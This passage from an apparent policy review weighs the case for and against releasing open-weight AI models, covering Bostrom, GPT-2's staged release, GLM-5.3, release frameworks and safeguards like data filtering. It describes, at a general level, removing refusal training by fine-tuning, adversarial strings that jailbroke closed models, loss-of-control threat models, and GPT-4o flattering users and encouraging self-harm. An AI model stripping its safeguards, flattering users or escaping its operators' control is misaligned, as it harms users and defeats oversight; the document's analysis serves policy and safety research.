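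The rule about secrecy has the same limit. It warns people against relying on defenses that work only while their design is hidden. It doesn't address withholding a model that is good at breaking into computers, because such a model is a tool for attacking other people's systems. The AI Frontiers article accepts that governments may control software designed for intrusion, but says that a general-purpose model is different because most of its uses are legitimate.

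### What changes as models become more dangerous

Releasing a model has benefits for privacy, adaptation and independent study, however capable the model becomes. These benefits are a reason to release even a dangerous model, though its harms could outweigh them. Researchers could get some of these benefits without a release if developers let approved people examine the weights under supervision.

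Whether well-meaning people can protect everyone else, as Howard hopes, depends on the kind of harm. Suppose ten million people download a model and ten of them want to do serious damage. If the ten look for flaws in common software, one defender who finds a flaw first can help millions of people by getting it fixed. If they try to start an epidemic, one success may be enough, and millions of well-meaning users can't easily counteract it.

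Both concentrated control of models and wide access to them become more dangerous as the models improve. Howard gives a reason to fear leaving the strongest models with a few companies. To show that publishing them is the best remedy, he would also have to show that public oversight or competition between closed developers would work less well.

Arguments that rest on a lack of evidence can change quickly. In August 2025, the AI Frontiers article could still claim that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. The following April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and some people called for limits on open weights. Lambert dismissed much of this in Interconnects as "fearmongering", recalling earlier alarms about open models and warning that broad restrictions could leave defenders less prepared. Interconnects also treated an open model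 soon matching Mythos as inevitable. On 30 October, Lambert published a post entitled "Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?" after a series of serious software flaws had come to light.

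## The case for keeping the most capable weights closed

People who want the most capable weights kept closed usually accept that open models are useful. They argue that some models are, or soon will be, so dangerous that publishing them would do more harm than good, and that a developer who misjudges this can't take the weights back. Some worry about what criminals or terrorists would do with a powerful model, while others worry that people will lose control of the models.

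### Nick Bostrom on openness and the race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, asked whether openness would be good for the world in the long run. He was writing two years before OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. He pointed out that a laboratory can be open about some parts of its work and closed about others, and he judged each kind of openness separately.

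| What a laboratory could share | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|
| Code, algorithms and scientific ideas | Good in the near term, but likely to tighten the race later |
| Safety techniques and analysis of risks | Good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else |
| What its systems can do and what it expects next | Mixed: helps society prepare, but may intensify the race |
| Its goals, values and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust |

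He expected sharing code and ideas to do good in the near term. Many people can use the same algorithm at once, so publishing it spreads existing techniques at very little cost. He was less sure about the effect on new research, because companies may invest less in discoveries they can't profit from. Still, he thought a laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, and that faster progress would be good for a while. One of his examples was self-driving cars, which might eventually prevent most of the world's 1.2 million road deaths a year.

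Nick Bostrom's main worry about openness was the final stage of the race to build superintelligent AI. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose the leading team has a working system but needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. A team two years ahead can take that time, but a team two months ahead would lose its lead by waiting, perhaps to someone less careful. A safety measure that made the system a hundred times slower would cause the same problem.

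More competitors also make it likelier that at least one is reckless. If each of n developers independently had a 5% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With three developers this is about 14%, and with twenty it is about 64%.

Bostrom thought openness had the advantage of making it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. But he feared that a world of many independent powers could not protect itself if technology came to favour attackers, for example if a destructive microbe became cheap to engineer but remained expensive to stop. He also doubted that rival AIs would keep each other in check, because systems built from the same template may share a flaw. Open weights make such copying easy, so a hidden fault in Alibaba's original Qwen models, for instance, could survive in many of the 160,000 modified versions.

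Bostrom's tentative conclusion depended on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of the world's people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want advanced AI sooner. For someone who gives future generations equal weight, he thought that the risk of a permanent catastrophe mattered more and that a closer race to build advanced AI would increase that risk.

He also considered a compromise in which a laboratory starts open and closes later. This could provide most of the early benefits of openness, but a laboratory that keeps the option of closing can't credibly promise to share advanced AI. OpenAI later took roughly this path.

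Bostrom was writing about code and ideas rather than weights. A rival who downloads weights gets a finished model but learns less about how to build a better one, so Bostrom's argument counts more strongly against publishing research methods than against releasing weights while keeping the training methods private. Open weights also aren't the main reason for today's close race, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other while keeping their best models closed.

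Open models limit how long a leader could wait without losing its lead. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. A six-month pause would use up most or all of that lead.

### When a model is too dangerous to publish

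Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) directly addressed the release of weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They thought sharing had done much more good than harm so far, and that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to cause the worst outcomes. But they expected some models in the near future to pose extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. Their main examples were biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

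"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" (2023) uses the term "highly capable" instead of "frontier" because a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus can still do so after newer models have overtaken it. This is a problem for any company that keeps its best model private and publishes last year's. The delay makes releasing the older model safer only if people have used the time to improve their defences.

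Misuse can also be cheap even when training is expensive. Seger and colleagues estimated that training Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while answering a 750-word prompt cost at most six cents. Someone attacking a power grid, for example, might need to find only one critical weakness.

Some supporters of keeping weights closed use a list of factors from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to judge whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. A publication gives attackers little if they could have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It gives defenders a lot if many people help look for a solution, and a good solution exists and is easy to distribute. Ordinary software often meets these conditions, but these supporters expect highly capable AI models to do so less often.

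Releasing one model can also expose weaknesses in others. Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the method also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Seger and colleagues still called their conclusion tentative, because the balance between attack and defence varies with the model and its use.

The paper suggests that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways. Independently chosen auditors could study a model through a research API, or through a "gated" download available only to approved people. Developers could bring in outside experts to attack a model before release, widen access in stages, and pay members of the public who report safety problems. The paper also suggests democratic oversight of how companies develop and govern AI, to spread control over it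 more widely.

These substitutes provide some benefits better than others. Auditors can do much of their checking without a public release. But a gated download depends on every recipient keeping the files private, and the first LLaMA model leaked within about a week. A research API avoids that risk but lets the developer watch the work and withdraw access. Neither lets a hospital keep its own permanent copy of the model. Democratic oversight would also need new laws or institutions, whereas a downloaded model gives people some independence immediately.

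Seger and colleagues said some models would be too risky to publish "at least initially", but might become safe to release once society was better prepared. In the meantime, they wanted developers to test what a model could do after fine-tuning, and governments to enforce safety rules through measures such as licensing, fines and liability law.

### What Anthropic asked for in July 2026

After reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Dario Amodei wrote on 27 July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they help businesses, developers and researchers and cost nothing except the computing power to run them.

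Amodei's greatest fear was that authoritarian governments, especially China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or impose severe repression. He considered open weights irrelevant to this danger because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for an army.

He also worried, though less, about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, which don't reliably do what their developers intend. He thought open weights could be riskier than closed ones in these cases, because developers can't easily supervise or withdraw them. But he saw no point in banning American businesses from using open weights, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

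He asked for three measures instead:

1. The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
2. Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he said lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would normally allow.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

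Amodei agreed with much of the July open letter supporting open weights, but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests to settle such questions, including whether open models are riskier at all.

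This is closer to deciding model by model than to a general rule against release, but the same test could be harder for an open model to pass. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, noted when assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. Amodei does not specify in his three measures which test results should block a release.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that the company had reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It was also the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign the letter. Critics, including White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does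 not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei agreed that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal and that he did not support one.

That answers the charge that Anthropic wanted a ban, but the measures it did support would also help its business. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese companies whose cheap models compete with Claude. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, though a large company can afford it more easily than a small one. Newsroom America (2026) reported that Anthropic published a warning in October about cyberattacks using GLM-5.3, again a competitor's model. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want evidence from people who don't sell models, though it doesn't make the company's arguments wrong.

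### Connor Leahy and others who go further

Few people openly campaign for a ban on open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that nobody had admitted to leading such a campaign, although parts of the Trump administration leaned towards a ban. Others object only to releasing certain abilities. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argued that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

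Connor Leahy defended EleutherAI's plans in 2021, but his position has since changed considerably. His company Conjecture kept its models private by default, and he now works for ControlAI, which campaigns against anyone developing superintelligence. If nobody should build such a system, keeping its weights private is not enough, and closed laboratories are as much of a problem as open ones.

Critics of Conjecture complained in *The CEO has been inconsistent over time regarding his position* that Leahy had switched from one extreme to the other without substantial new evidence or much public explanation, and warned that he might change course again. His earlier position was less extreme than they suggested, since even in 2021 he set a limit on what EleutherAI would release. But Conjecture's policy gave much more weight to the dangers of publishing.

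One possible reason for caution is that existing models may already be close to general AI and lack only the right scaffolding, meaning software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its own work. *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, an online discussion, tentatively attributes this view to Leahy. Releasing weights would let far more people experiment with scaffolding easily, so someone would probably find a working version sooner. The discussion also gives a reason to doubt that releases mainly speed up AI, which is that a finished model seems more useful for checking its safety than for training a better one.

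### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse requires a person who intends harm and a model that gives that person significant help. Keeping the weights private makes misuse harder, though not impossible, because the developer can still refuse requests and close accounts.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Keeping weights private does less to prevent it than to prevent deliberate misuse, because the most capable models already run inside closed laboratories, and a danger that comes with greater ability would probably appear there first.

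*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, argues that open release still makes loss of control more likely, because Anthropic's precautions protect only the systems it runs, and many other people would run a powerful open model, some with hardly any precautions.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)* argues that open models might go rogue and spread across the internet, but probably would not gain much power that way. AIs working inside influential institutions seem more dangerous, it argues, because they would start with access to power. Those institutions could use open models too, but the danger would then come from what they let the model do, and a closed model would pose it as well.

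In their risk framework, Concordia AI and Z.ai find no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk of losing control of AI. Z.ai benefits from this finding because it publishes its models' weights, and good evidence may be hard to get before a serious failure. For now, misuse is a much stronger reason to keep weights private than loss of control. Developers still have reason to test for both. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

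### If other developers release anyway

A laboratory that keeps its weights private may achieve little if another publishes an equally capable model. The best-known open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and Hedlin argues that the US will cede open-weight development to China unless it builds safer models of its own. Criminals could use the Chinese models while law-abiding people had no American alternative.

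Hedlin's proposal would help ordinary users more than it would hinder criminals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison, so a more careful American open model could reduce accidental or casual misuse. A determined attacker could still remove its safeguards or use a different model.

When the leading laboratory withholds a model, nobody else can publish one as good until they catch up, which on the July estimate takes four to seven months for cyber abilities. A company gains the world almost no time by withholding a model that is no better than those already available. A delay of several months could be very useful for fixing software flaws, provided defenders can use the closed model to find them. It would be far too short to prepare for an engineered pandemic if preparation takes years, as Amodei expects.

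Other developers may also become more cautious. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called for openness in a July speech, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thought China had not yet decided how to balance the two.

In December, DeepSeek set conditions for publishing its own weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The company assesses cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control separately. In each area, it compares a new model with those that already exist:

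- If the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight one, DeepSeek can release it.
- If it matches or exceeds that model, it needs further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval.
- If it reaches the top tier, at the global frontier, DeepSeek must document that it is safely below the company's "red lines" before publishing the weights.

Comparing a model only with existing open ones lets each company publish something slightly more dangerous than the last release and truthfully say that it added little. After ten such releases, the total increase in danger could be large. DeepSeek's red lines set a fixed limit, but only in the top tier, and the company can change its own policy.

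Governments could try to rely less on developers' voluntary restraint. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain. Amodei wants to restrict access to chips partly because a company without enough of them can't train the most dangerous models. But chip shortages are one reason Chinese developers publish weights, so the same policy could make their models weaker and more likely to be open.

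Amodei acknowledges that mandatory testing would work only if it were global, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would also suffer from an engineered pandemic. That reasoning is less convincing for cyberattacks, which a government can aim at its rivals.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, expects open models to matter less than this debate assumes. In an exchange quoted in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, he suggested that by the time a dangerous model became public, governments would have far stronger closed systems that could probably find and stop a terrorist group using it. The post argues that this would require worldwide surveillance of AI users, which few AI leaders openly support and no country could introduce alone. Its author does not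 want to regulate open models today and hopes people will use the remaining time to find an alternative to both regulation and mass surveillance.

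## The case for deciding model by model

One view is that most models should be free to download but a few should not. No general rule can then determine how to release a model, because the danger depends on the model. The developer has to find out what the model can do, then decide who gets it, in what form and when. Anthropic's call for mandatory testing and DeepSeek's conditions for publishing its weights are both close to this view. OpenAI tried this approach in 2019, when few people outside the field had heard of language models.

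### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model was trained on text from about eight million web pages and could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions. It withheld the others, along with the training data and code, because it feared people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

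| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI gave the larger versions to outside researchers and looked for signs of misuse. It published the findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had written. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last increase was small, which OpenAI took as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, which the company thought too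 low to rely on alone.

OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the models. It could search forums and ask its partners, but it couldn't see what people did with downloaded copies, so it could have missed some cases.

Many researchers disliked the delay. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, since nobody could check results from a model they didn't have. Others thought the delay was pointless because the method was public. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original less than three months later.

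A year before he helped start EleutherAI, Connor Leahy also trained a copy and announced that he would publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he held it back, partly to support the habit of pausing before a release. His copy turned out to be weaker than the original. OpenAI's caution persuaded some people to wait, but a single team that disagreed ended the delay.

Staging a release by size also has a technical limit, since tests of the smaller models give little warning of an ability that appears only in the largest. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were a fair guide to the largest because all four wrote the same kind of text, with varying skill. Developers now tend to stage by audience instead, giving the finished model to a few partners, then to customers of a hosted service, and finally to everyone.

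### What the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework weighs

Concordia AI and Z.ai turned this approach into a written procedure in November 2026. Tse and colleagues apply it only to open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous areas approach or match the frontier. A developer considering such a release has to judge four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, under what rules and with what oversight. Once the weights are public, this could be anything from a hospital to a private computer.
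- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without its safeguards, especially where it supplies the one skill an attacker would otherwise lack.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover, for instance by repairing software quickly or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

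The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore be acceptable next year, after better defences have spread.

Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models should cross the threshold at a lower level of ability than closed ones. They give no formula, but a simple product shows the reasoning:

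expected harm = attempts at misuse × share that get past the controls × chance of success × damage

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a closed model, and the developer's filters and account checks stop 95% of them, so 50 get through. If all 1,000 had the weights and could remove the safeguards, the expected harm would be 20 times as great. An open model would have to be a twentieth as useful to each attacker to cause the same expected harm as the closed one. The true figures are unknown, and the controls on closed models also fail, so the gap may be much smaller.

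The resources needed to retrain a released model protect it less than they might seem to. Tse and colleagues sort possible attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like the developer's own. Most ordinary users couldn't retrain a very large model, but they could download a version that one professional team had stripped of its safeguards and published. The developer should therefore test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make, instead of the one it plans to publish.

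The results place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have altered | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protections | Widens access in stages, admits approved researchers, or offers a hosted service while it considers releasing the weights |
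| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for an unacceptable outcome, such as serious help with a biological attack | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

The amount of testing also varies. A model that exceeds the best closed ones should get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. This saves effort but, as Seger and colleagues warned, a model can remain dangerous after newer ones overtake it.

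Developers should test a model again whenever they make a material change to its data, training, design or tools. GLM-5.3, for example, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training, so the assessment of the older model would have missed GLM-5.3's new hacking skills.

The yellow zone is the hardest to use. Filters, account checks and limiting access to approved users make a yellow model tolerable, but releasing the weights removes all of these safeguards. Waiting a month doesn't make the model green unless something changes in that time. Further tests could show that it is less dangerous than the developer feared, society could become better prepared, or the developer could find a safeguard that still works after release.

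### An invented model

Suppose a company finishes Heron, a 400-billion-parameter model for writing and repairing software, and tests it by asking it to carry out 100 simulated attacks on computer systems. With its safety training in place, Heron completes 8. After engineers fine-tune a copy to obey every request, the copy completes 40. The best open-weight model already available completes 25 after the same fine-tuning, and the best closed model 60.

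The relevant capability figure is 40, because others could repeat the engineers' work. At one byte per parameter, Heron fits on a single eight-chip server that outsiders can rent, and the company would not see how they used it. A skilled team could publish a copy that doesn't refuse requests within days. Large cloud companies would fix the flaws that Heron exploits within a week, but many hospitals would take months.

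The company puts Heron in the yellow zone. It offers the model through its own servers, with filters, and gives early access to the people who maintain the software in the test. Two months later the maintainers have fixed many of the flaws, and the obedient copy completes only 27 attacks, barely more than the older open model. Two reviewers who both follow the framework could still disagree about what to do next. One would now publish the weights. The other would wait until the hospitals had installed the repairs, and would add that Heron can probably find flaws in programs outside the test.

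If the obedient copy had taken over a power station's controls without human help, the company would have had good reason to put it in the red zone. The most useful result in this example is the difference between 8 and 40, which the company would have missed if it had tested only the version it meant to publish.

### GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.ai made a decision of this kind three months before the framework came out. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for about two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had let the model practise finding security flaws in controlled environments. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability then "developed faster than we expected". In Z.ai's own tests, the model found flaws about as well as the best closed models but was much worse at turning those flaws into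 attacks.

Z.ai first gave the model to selected security partners in controlled settings, then offered broader access and its hosted service, and released the weights last. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that a "trusted access" programme would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

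Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously cited safety in public as its reason for delaying a release of weights. Chinese developers had been publishing strong models quickly, and he took the delay as a sign that they were handling risk in a more sophisticated way. He isn't neutral, since he gave feedback on the framework that Concordia AI later wrote with Z.ai, in which GLM-5.3 is an example of staged access. But because the company gave its reason publicly, outsiders can hold it to that reasoning when it releases its next model.

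Critics told Reuters that such safeguards become harder to enforce once people can download a model and alter it. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the weights. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's page and warned that open-weight models whose cyber skills approach those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models for as long as they offer them. Both companies compete with Z.ai and sell access to closed models.

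Two weeks was enough time to run many tests, let partners look for obvious problems, and do more safety training, although people with the weights could try to undo that training. It was a short time for fixing software flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws, normally gives developers 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Z.ai claimed that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

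IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai released the weights on the evening of 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the same date, while noze's *GLM-5.3* puts the release three days earlier. The licence requires a security review only for companies above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. The review therefore applies to the companies best able to monitor their customers, but not to a criminal gang running the model on a rented server.

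Z.ai's model card lists the model's scores on hacking tests but no findings from the safety evaluation. Outsiders can see that Z.ai waited, but the card doesn't show whether the evaluation changed anything or what result would have stopped the release. By early September, the model could no longer be recalled. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads in the previous month, though some of those will be repeat downloads by the same people or automated systems, and most people don't have the 217 GB of memory that KIberblick gave as the minimum for running the model.

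Z.ai applied different conditions to a smaller model with the same version number. In the last week of August it released GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence. People had already been trying the model anonymously as "Ox Alpha", according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026), which uses Z.ai's former name.

### Who should judge the developer

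OpenAI decided when GPT-2 was safe enough to publish, and Z.ai did the same for GLM-5.3, though each had an interest in the outcome. A developer that wants customers or prestige has a reason to judge its model harmless. Selling hosted access also gives it a reason to judge the model dangerous for a while, since Z.ai, for example, could earn money from its own service before other companies had the weights they needed to compete.

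In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose similar tiers of access but want outsiders to help define them. Most models would remain free to download. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could get the weights, as with the medical records in UK Biobank. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no arrangement was safe enough, the developer would not release the model at all.

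Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues think that without common standards, one company's caution achieves little. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek had published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. Such an index is weak evidence of what a model knows about weapons, as they partly concede, but no shared test existed that could have settled the comparison.

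OpenAI was more careful with its gpt-oss models, but its approach had the same weakness. It delayed the models in July 2025 for extra safety tests and fine-tuned them for malicious tasks, much as the invented company did with Heron. OpenAI concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this approach sensible but object that OpenAI made the decision without outside oversight and compared its models with a baseline that keeps changing. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

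Outside testing takes longer than developers have been allowing. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. At that pace, an assessment of GLM-5.3 begun on the day it was announced would have ended about a week after the release. Testers could start earlier if developers gave them the weights in advance, but a Chinese company may hesitate to hand an unreleased model to an American agency, and an American company would have similar doubts about a Chinese agency.

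### How vague the thresholds are

Tse and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by "holistic judgment", without a separate test for each of the four factors they weigh. *Beyond the Binary* sets no numerical limits either. A developer under commercial pressure could use that freedom to put almost any model in the zone it prefers.

Experts would struggle to supply exact numbers. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both found that current systems couldn't create a biological threat on their own and that people still needed considerable expertise. But the Academies concentrated on specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins, while RAND studied general language models and was much more alarmed. A regulator could set quite different limits depending on which report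 it used.

A fixed threshold can also mislead, because a model might score just below it on a test and then easily exceed it once someone connects the model to better tools. That is a good reason to leave some room for judgement, but developers should still explain their decisions. A developer could announce, before testing a model, which results would delay or prevent its release, much as Marin publishes forecasts of its training runs. Z.ai gave a reason for waiting, but its model card set no such condition, so the two-week wait could have ended the same way whatever the tests found.

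### What a delay is worth

If staged releases always end with public weights, they only postpone an irreversible step. This criticism applies to both GPT-2 and GLM-5.3, whose developers eventually published everything they had held back. The delay is still worthwhile if people use the time to do something with a lasting effect.

During OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2, researchers built a detector, studied how people responded to the model's text, and compared versions of different sizes. Two weeks with GLM-5.3 before its release could give some defenders a head start, but the benefit would depend on who they were. The maintainer of a program that millions use can help more people than a security company that protects its own customers. Z.ai's "Open Source Shield" initiative offered such maintainers audits of selected open-source projects and access to the model. It would have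 done more good if it had come before the release and Z.ai had waited for those projects to distribute their fixes.

The approach also has to allow for some models never being released. A developer that treats every yellow model as a green one that needs a few more weeks has adopted release by default with a waiting period. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe to release, which would leave most of the world without direct access to them. People who fear concentrated power could reasonably reject the scheme for that reason, even if they accept every test in it.

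### Who gets through the gate

Access restrictions tend to favour organisations that somebody already trusts. A large security company has lawyers, references and a recognisable name, while a volunteer who maintains important software may have none of these. Z.ai made this complaint about Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai then began its own launch with a select group of partners.

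The comparison with medical databases has the same problem. Biomedical archives usually deal with researchers through a university or similar institution, which can promise to protect the data and take responsibility for a breach. Many of the people who built EleutherAI's first models had no such institutional backing. A sandbox could give them access more safely, because they would never hold the weights, but its owner could watch their work and cut off their access.

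Testing also costs money. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that controlled access needs continuing investment, staff and infrastructure, and note that community projects such as EleutherAI's typically lack formal release rules or systematic studies of possible threats. Amazon or Meta can pay for such measures more easily than a non-profit with a few dozen staff. Applying the same requirements to every model could drive small groups out while barely affecting the companies whose power worries supporters of open release.

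The framework avoids much of this by exempting models well below the frontier from the heavier requirements. Ai2 and Marin could carry on largely as they do now. A small group would face the full cost only if its model came close to the frontier, where it could do as much damage as anyone else's. Public testing bodies could then evaluate the model for free, and governments could pay for secure access, as they already do for scientific supercomputers.

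## Whether safeguards can survive release

Developers could release more models if built-in safeguards kept working on other people's computers. Researchers have tried removing hazardous text from the training data, training models to resist later changes, and confining hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete.

### What remains in the weights

Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer filter requests, ban accounts or withdraw a faulty version, so only the safeguards inside the weights remain. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. A developer can publish filtering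 software alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off.

The most common safeguard inside the weights is refusal training, which further training can usually undo. In a December 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of Hugging Face models whose publishers had deliberately removed the safeguards at about 7,000. People can also weaken safeguards by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that even fine-tuning on harmless material made models more likely to answer harmful requests. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

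Refusal training teaches a model not to use certain knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights. "Unlearning" methods try to remove it from a finished model, but they have mostly only suppressed it, and a little more training brings it back. So researchers have looked for ways to keep a model from learning the material in the first place.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea on biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models were identical except that some were trained on filtered data.

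The filter had two stages. The team first used a language model to draw up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. A simple program then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was fewer than 10% of them. In the second stage, a small model trained on examples labelled by experts classified each flagged document as hazardous or ordinary science. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

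In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and dropped everything the program had flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. A milder version used the second stage in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

The team tested the models with questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general tests outside biology. The team then trained them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards.

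That is a large improvement on a low starting point. The 305 million tokens were about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, and the extra training took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $136 at $4 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to do this could easily continue for longer. They think getting good data would be harder, since an earlier group had spent over $200,000 on the harmless documents and questions used in these tests. Dangerous material should be harder to collect, and people with the expertise to collect it would need the model less. But nobody has measured how much effort it would take to assemble a useful collection.

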